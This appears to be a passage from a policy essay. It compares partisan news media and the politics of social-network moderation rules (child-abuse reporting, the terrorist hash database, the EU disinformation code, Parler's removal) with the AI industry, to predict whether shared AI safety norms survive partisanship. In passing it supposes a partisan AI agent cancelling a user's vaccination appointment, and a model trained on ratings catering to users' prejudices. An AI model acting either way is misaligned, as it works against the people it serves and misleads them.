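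On 27 February 2020, the Fox host Laura Ingraham called the Democrats the "pandemic party". On 10 March, Sean Hannity compared the country's 30 or so Covid-19 deaths with a weekend of shootings in Chicago, and said there was no "widespread hysteria" about the shootings. Hannity began to call the virus a crisis after President Trump declared a national emergency on 13 March. Ingraham was still disputing the value of social distancing at the end of April. CNN and MSNBC broadcast early warnings that the virus was serious.

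Simonov, Sacher and colleagues (2022), in *The Persuasive Effect of Fox News*, combined local viewing figures with location data from about 8 million mobile phones. They also needed the channel-number method. *The safest time to fly*, another study of Fox and social distancing, points out that rural people tend to watch more Fox and have more trouble avoiding travel. A simple comparison would therefore attribute to Fox some travel that was due to living far from shops.

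A 10 percent increase in Fox viewing in a postal district reduced the share of people staying at home by 0.76 percentage points, or 76 people in a district of 10,000. The results for CNN and MSNBC were inconclusive, although they suggested a smaller effect in the opposite direction. The Fox estimate is also uncertain, because it was 1.3 points in an earlier version by Simonov and colleagues (2020).

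The difference lasted into the vaccination campaign. *Cable news and COVID-19 vaccine uptake* found that from the first week of May 2021, counties that watched more Fox had lower uptake, while viewing of CNN and MSNBC made no significant difference. This correlation is weaker evidence on its own because these counties also differ in their politics, so the study also uses channel numbers.

Simonov and colleagues have two pieces of evidence that Fox had an effect of its own, beyond Republicans following Trump. The effect was largest in late March and April, when the White House was recommending social distancing and several Fox hosts still opposed it. It was also strongest in the areas that had voted most heavily for Democrats in 2016, where fewer people would have followed the president's lead.

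The studies can't show whether viewers were swayed by what Hannity and Ingraham said about the virus that month or by a general distrust of scientists learned from years of watching Fox. This matters for safety because a channel can correct a false report in a day, but restoring trust in experts takes longer. Comparing two Fox programmes that covered the virus differently would help to separate the explanations. Another team made this comparison with the audiences of Hannity and Tucker Carlson, but its evidence on behaviour was self-reported by about 1,000 people.

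Simonov and colleagues found that people stayed at home less, but this does not prove that more people died. They left out infections and deaths because the data were unreliable and too coarse to match with local viewing. The channel-number method also measures the effect on people who watch more Fox because it is nearby in the line-up. Devoted fans, who would find it at any number, may react differently.

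The main limitation of this evidence for AI is that it all concerns audiences. Staying at home depended on millions of people, so Fox's viewers could weaken the measure by ignoring it. Only a few companies test models for dangerous abilities, and a chatbot's users can weaken a developer's precautions only indirectly, by switching to a product with fewer of them or voting for politicians who oppose them. The studies make that indirect route more plausible because they show that a partisan source can turn part of the public against a precaution, even when the public's own health is at stake.

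### What the history predicts for AI models

Companies that spend the most on training will probably try to avoid a partisan identity. A leading model is expensive to build but cheap to offer to each additional user, so its developer has the same reason to appeal to everyone that a big-city publisher had in 1920. ChatGPT's roughly equal popularity with both parties fits this prediction. xAI is the exception. Musk would have a high *r* in the publisher's formula because he cares about the politics and can afford to lose some customers over it. A second leading developer courting one party would be strong evidence against the prediction.

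Openly partisan AI products are likely to multiply at the cheap end of the market. Newspapers had to buy presses, but Gab can rebrand or retune a model that somebody else has paid for. Cheaper production made newspapers less partisan because it rewarded scale, but cheaper tuning is likely to have the opposite effect because it removes the need for scale.

In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, rival newspapers exaggerate their politics so that they don't have to compete as hard on price. Whether rival chatbots do the same should depend on how they make money. Many people use chatbots for free, and a developer that doesn't charge has more to gain from appealing to the middle of the market. If partisan chatbots come to rely on subscriptions, their slant should grow. This is also a reason to prefer Hall's proposal that one company offer several political viewpoints to a market in which each viewpoint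 has its own company, because a single owner has no reason to exaggerate the differences between its versions.

The AI model people get by default may matter more than the one they choose. Fox News changed the votes of people who came across it at a convenient channel number. People can come across an AI assistant in a similar way when it is built into a phone, a car or a social network, as Grok already is on X and in Teslas. Studies that look only at people who deliberately pick a political chatbot would miss those who use the assistant that comes with a product.

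Common precautions will probably survive in a partisan market until someone with a large audience attacks one of them. Fox and CNN had been political opposites for years, but Fox's effect on staying at home grew sharply only in early March 2020, as people began to dispute the precaution. For AI, the warning sign would therefore be a popular chatbot, or its owner, telling users that tests for biological weapons are a form of censorship, rather than a growing gap between models' answers on tax or immigration. Researchers could check for this now by asking each model to assess such tests, and repeating the question every few months.

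### Where the comparison fails

A newspaper prints the same words for everyone, so its rivals can answer it, and a reader who buys two papers can see what each has left out. A chatbot answers one person at a time, usually in private, where nobody else can see what it leaves out, and the next user may get a different answer. For chatbots, the only close counterpart to the independent papers that exposed Teapot Dome to Republican readers is researchers who test models in bulk.

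*AI's Political Architecture* adds that people treat AI as an adviser rather than a broadcaster, which may make them more open to its political cues, and that they can't easily see the assumptions behind its answers. AI systems also increasingly act on their users' behalf, so a partisan model could cancel a user's vaccination appointment, whereas Fox could only discourage people from getting vaccinated.

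An editor has to decide to cater to readers' prejudices and can be embarrassed about it, but a developer that trains a model on user ratings may cater to users' prejudices without noticing.

Other differences should make AI less partisan than television. People watch Fox or MSNBC largely for politics, while most requests to a chatbot are about something else. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, readers who care only about accuracy get news without slant, and someone who wants working code or the right dose of a medicine is that kind of reader. Users would soon complain if a developer let politics make those answers worse.

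The news business never had an equivalent of the most serious AI precautions, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release. Partisan newspapers could mislead their readers, but they didn't pose the dangers those tests look for. Their history therefore can't be used to predict whether an AI company under political pressure would let its model answer questions about making nerve gas.

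## The split among social networks and their common moderation rules

Social networks resemble AI developers more closely than newspapers do, because rival networks already shared rules against serious harm when their market began to divide politically. Some of those rules are still in force, while others have been narrowed or dropped.

### How far the networks have divided

Gab opened in 2016 and Parler in 2018, both with looser rules than Twitter or Facebook. According to Fortune (2021), Parler had 15 million users at its peak, mostly conservatives, and many joined because the older networks had begun fact-checking posts. Trump's company launched Truth Social in early 2022. Elon Musk bought Twitter that October, loosened its rules and later renamed it X. Some users who disliked the change moved to Meta's Threads or to Bluesky, a small network that began as a project inside Twitter.

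The new networks have small audiences for the attention they get. In a 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,511 American adults, 4 percent said they ever used Truth Social (7 percent of Republicans and 1 percent of Democrats). Pew's *Americans' Social Media Use 2025* (2025) found that 8 percent used Threads and 4 percent used Bluesky. YouTube reached 84 percent in both years.

Use of X had fallen from 21 to 18 percent by 2026, but 20 percent of Republicans and 19 percent of Democrats still used it. The survey doesn't show how often they used it or what they thought of it. Still, the networks have divided much more by ownership and reputation than by audience. The common rules therefore matter most on the large networks that people in both parties use.

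### Reports of child sexual abuse

American companies that learn of child sexual abuse material on their services must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes the reports to the police. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports for the year.

Both parties have continued to support this rule. In 2024 Congress extended it to child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children, and raised the maximum fine for a first violation from $150,000 to $850,000. Platforms' reports of trafficking rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025, according to NCMEC figures quoted by Sen. Ossoff's office. Trafficking is unlikely to have grown twelvefold in two years, so most of the rise probably came from companies reporting cases they had not been required to report before.

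The law doesn't require companies to look for abuse, remove it after reporting it or include enough detail in their reports for an investigation, as Coffren (2025) pointed out in testimony to the Senate for NCMEC. Congress can't easily order companies to search, because they would then be acting as agents of the government and courts could throw out the evidence they found, as Techdirt explains. At the end of 2025, 78 companies were voluntarily using NCMEC's list of *hashes*, digital fingerprints that let a computer recognise a known image or video.

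Companies also follow the law unevenly. X submitted 870,503 reports in 2023 and 686,176 in 2024. In a letter to the company, Republican senator Marsha Blackburn (2025) called the 21 percent drop "deeply troubling." The lower count could mean there was less abuse or less searching for it.

Companies' failures to include enough detail in their reports don't follow party lines. NCMEC names 12 companies that made at least 100 reports in 2025 and left the information needed to locate the offence out of more than half of them. The list includes xAI, Zoom, the dating app Grindr and Amazon's AI division. Amazon AI Services sent more than a million reports, and investigators could act on none of them, according to The Washington Times (2026). NCMEC says that xAI, Amazon and Grindr all improved in early 2026, around the time that the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee demanded explanations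 from several of the companies.

### The database of terrorist content

In 2017 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a voluntary body that runs a shared database of hashes. When a member finds a video of a terrorist attack, it can add the video's hash to the database. Other members can then detect the same video if someone uploads it to their sites, and each member decides for itself whether to remove it.

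X left GIFCT in 2025. GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) says X wanted to concentrate on its own safety work. According to a Sunday Times story summarised by the Khaleej Times, relations had been strained because other members thought X's seat on the board damaged the group's credibility while Hamas material circulated on X.

The scheme nevertheless grew in 2025, when a record seven companies joined, including TikTok, Snap and Anthropic, and brought the membership to 39. The database held about 2.4 million hashes by the end of that year. GIFCT's *News & Updates* records joint responses to attacks in Canada and Germany in the summer of 2026.

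Two features probably helped GIFCT's shared hash database survive. Its criteria cover content that members broadly agree on, and at first they covered only groups on a United Nations sanctions list. Members can also share hashes without accepting anyone else's judgment about what to delete. The drawback is that few members check one another's work, and only about 2 percent of the hashes had any feedback from another company.

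### The European disinformation code

The EU's code on disinformation began in 2018 as voluntary promises on matters such as political advertising, fact-checking and access for researchers. Musk withdrew Twitter, now X, from it in May 2023, according to Courthouse News' *Facebook, TikTok harden EU commitment to tackle disinformation* (2025). The company was still bound by the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, and the EU began investigating X under the DSA that December, partly over disinformation.

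The other large platforms stayed but promised less. In early 2025 the EU was about to make the code part of the DSA system, so independent auditors would check each company's promises every year. Companies could choose which of the code's 132 measures to accept. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* found that the average platform accepted about 77 in 2022 and 53 in 2025. Acceptance of fact-checking measures fell the most, by 64 percent.

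| Service | Owner | Measures accepted in 2022 | Measures accepted in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Search | Microsoft | 75 | 33 |
| LinkedIn | Microsoft | 99 | 47 |
| TikTok | ByteDance | 114 | 72 |
| YouTube | Google | 77 | 58 |
| Facebook | Meta | 112 | 96 |

Fear of the audits explains which companies cut their promises most better than American politics does. LinkedIn, for example, complained that terms such as "media literacy" were too vague to audit. The new documents appeared two days after Trump's second inauguration, but Meta, whose chief executive had just publicly attacked fact-checkers, cut its promises much less than Microsoft did. TikTok kept some promises to fact-checkers only if similar platforms did the same, much as some AI developers now make their safety pledges depend on what their rivals do.

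The code was still operating in 2026. Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok filed reports in March, the first since the code became part of the DSA system, according to the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026). The French climate-media group QuotaClimat signed the code in October, according to Torrente's *QuotaClimat rejoint le Code de conduite sur la désinformation du DSA* (2026). EU DisinfoLab (2026), a research group, objects that the code does not define success and has no mechanism for holding platforms to their promises. It also notes that Europe's digital regulators did not mention the code at their latest board meeting.

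### Fact-checking, and the complaint that it was partisan

From 2016 Meta paid outside organisations to rate posts on Facebook. Meta put a warning label on posts they rated false and showed those posts to fewer people. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, ended the programme in the United States and said fact-checkers had been "too politically biased and have destroyed more trust than they have created". Many conservatives had said the same for years, and Fox News called the programme "biased" in its own news reporting.

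PolitiFact, one of the organisations Meta paid, replied correctly that fact-checkers did not remove anyone's posts. But a rating could reduce a post's audience, and people had some reason to resent a contractor having that power. Fact-checkers also choose what to check. Indicator describes a French study in which a researcher worked with the AFP news agency's fact-checkers for 18 months and found that the fact-checkers skipped some claims because they lacked time or definitive evidence. Such choices can favour one side even if every published rating is correct.

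However, Zuckerberg gave no evidence of bias. Unequal results would not prove it either, since, as Renault and colleagues noted, crowds of ordinary people also rate Republican posts inaccurate more often. The French study also found that the programme could reduce the reach of false posts, so ending it meant losing that benefit.

Meta replaced the American fact-checkers with its own version of Community Notes. Indicator analyzed posts that AFP's American bureau had fact-checked since April 2025 and found that, by September 2026, only 3 percent of those on Instagram carried a note, compared with 20.5 percent on X. Meta says that notes appear on twice as many posts a day as fact-checks once did. Both can be true if volunteers correct many posts but avoid, or can't agree on, the ones that professional fact-checkers consider important.

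Outside the United States, Meta renewed many fact-checking contracts to the end of 2026, often at much lower pay. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) found that Meta's share of surveyed fact-checkers' revenue had fallen from 45.5 to 34.3 percent in a year. In September 2026 Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries, according to Engadget's *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried*. The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reports that the company's oversight board urged it to keep professional fact-checking as well.

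### What Parler's suppliers demanded

In January 2021 three companies imposed a minimum moderation standard on Parler, a social network that had advertised its lack of restrictions. Rioters had used Parler and other networks to organise the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January. Two days later Google removed Parler from its app store. According to The Hill's *Tech giants crack down on Parler for lack of content moderation*, Google accepted that people could reasonably debate content policies, but said it required "robust moderation for egregious content".

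Gurman (2021) reported in *Apple boots conservative social site Parler from App Store* that Apple gave Parler 24 hours to produce a moderation plan. Parler proposed some changes. According to Neowin, Apple judged them insufficient, removed the app on 9 January and said it could return once Parler had shown that it could moderate effectively. Amazon stopped hosting Parler the next night.

Amazon set a minimum standard for moderation in its letter to Parler, quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The company said it respected Parler's right to decide what to allow, but would not serve a customer "unable to effectively identify and remove content that encourages or incites violence". It had sent Parler 98 examples of such content in the weeks before the letter.

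In April, Apple told two Republican members of Congress that Parler could return to its app store, and one of them, Ken Buck, called this a "huge win for free speech". Parler returned on 17 May. Apple still defended the ban, according to The Washington Times (2021). By then Parler was also back on the web, which suggests that Amazon was easier to replace than Apple. Many companies rent out servers, whereas iPhone owners have to get their apps from Apple.

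Conservatives could fairly complain of uneven treatment. Facebook and Twitter were far larger than Parler and probably carried more incitement in total, yet they stayed in the app stores. The suppliers would answer that they judged whether a company could deal with such posts, since no large network is free of them. That test is sensible, but the timing weakens their defense. Apple had sent Parler several notices before the riot, according to The Market Online, but removed the app only after people had died at the Capitol.

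### Does it help to have a law or a supplier behind a rule?

Rules backed by law or by a supplier might survive political division better than voluntary rules about disputed speech. This could be because of who enforces the rules or because of what they are about, and the four common rules differ in ways that make it possible to distinguish these explanations.

| | Some legal backing | Voluntary |
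|---|---|---|
| **Content that both parties condemn** | Child abuse reports: continue, often with poor detail | Terrorist content database: has grown, though X left |
| **Disputed speech** | EU disinformation code: continues without X and with fewer promises | Meta's fact-checking in the US: ended |

A shared rule's subject seems to matter at least as much as its enforcement. The terrorist content database has no legal backing and has done better than the European code, which has some. NCMEC's voluntary hash list has lasted too. This is far from proof, since there is only one example of each kind and one of those is subject to European politics. Subject and enforcement also affect each other, because legislators find it easier to pass a law against something everybody condemns.

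Giving a common practice legal backing can weaken it. Companies promised less under the European code because they faced the prospect of audits. European privacy rules also bar platforms from scanning for child abuse material without a legal exception, and a temporary exception expired on 3 April 2026, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*. When the same restriction first applied, in December 2020, reports concerning EU countries fell by about 58 percent. Companies and child-protection groups both wanted the scanning, so partisanship had little to do with it.

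Legal requirements make the clearest difference for X, the company least willing to cooperate. X left the disinformation code and the terrorist content database, but it can't opt out of its legal duty to report child abuse. A senator from the party Musk supports was among those who held it to that duty.

### What this predicts for AI

On this evidence, AI developers with opposing politics should be able to keep common rules on biological weapons, hacking and child abuse images, as long as the public sees the rules as being about those harms. They are much less likely to keep common rules on how models handle disputed facts. A developer or government that puts both kinds of rules into one code risks losing the rules on those harms too.

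However, an AI developer that abandoned shared safety norms would do more damage than a social network that left a shared database. After X left the terrorist content database, the 39 remaining members still shared hashes. But someone who wants help making a nerve agent needs only one capable model that will provide it, so a common refusal works only if every capable developer keeps to it. The case for a law is therefore stronger for AI than it was for social networks.

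Such a law would have to specify what developers must report. Otherwise a developer could publish a safety framework or test results too vague for anyone to check, much as Amazon sent NCMEC reports that no investigator could use.

Suppliers could enforce a minimum on small AI companies without waiting for a law. Four kinds have some power to do so:

- **App stores.** Apple lists Gab's chatbot app and could remove it, as it removed Parler. Users could still reach the chatbot through a browser.
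- **Cloud companies.** Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out the computers that many AI products run on. They also sell AI of their own, so a developer they cut off could accuse them of getting rid of a competitor.
- **Model suppliers.** OpenAI could cut off Gab, and Perplexity could cut off Truth Social, but either customer could switch to an open model.
- **Chipmakers.** Nvidia could refuse further sales to a reckless developer, but it can't see what a model does on the chips it has already sold.

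All of them have more power over a company like Gab than over xAI, which trains its own models in its own data centres. Grok still depends on the app stores to reach many phones, but Apple and Google would find it far harder to remove an app owned by Musk than to remove Parler, which had 15 million users and few powerful allies.

Enforcing minimum standards has also become riskier for suppliers since 2021. After Apple removed Parler, two Republicans in Congress demanded answers from the company. When Anthropic, also a supplier setting terms for a customer, insisted on two limits in its Pentagon contract, the government responded by trying to ban it from all federal work.
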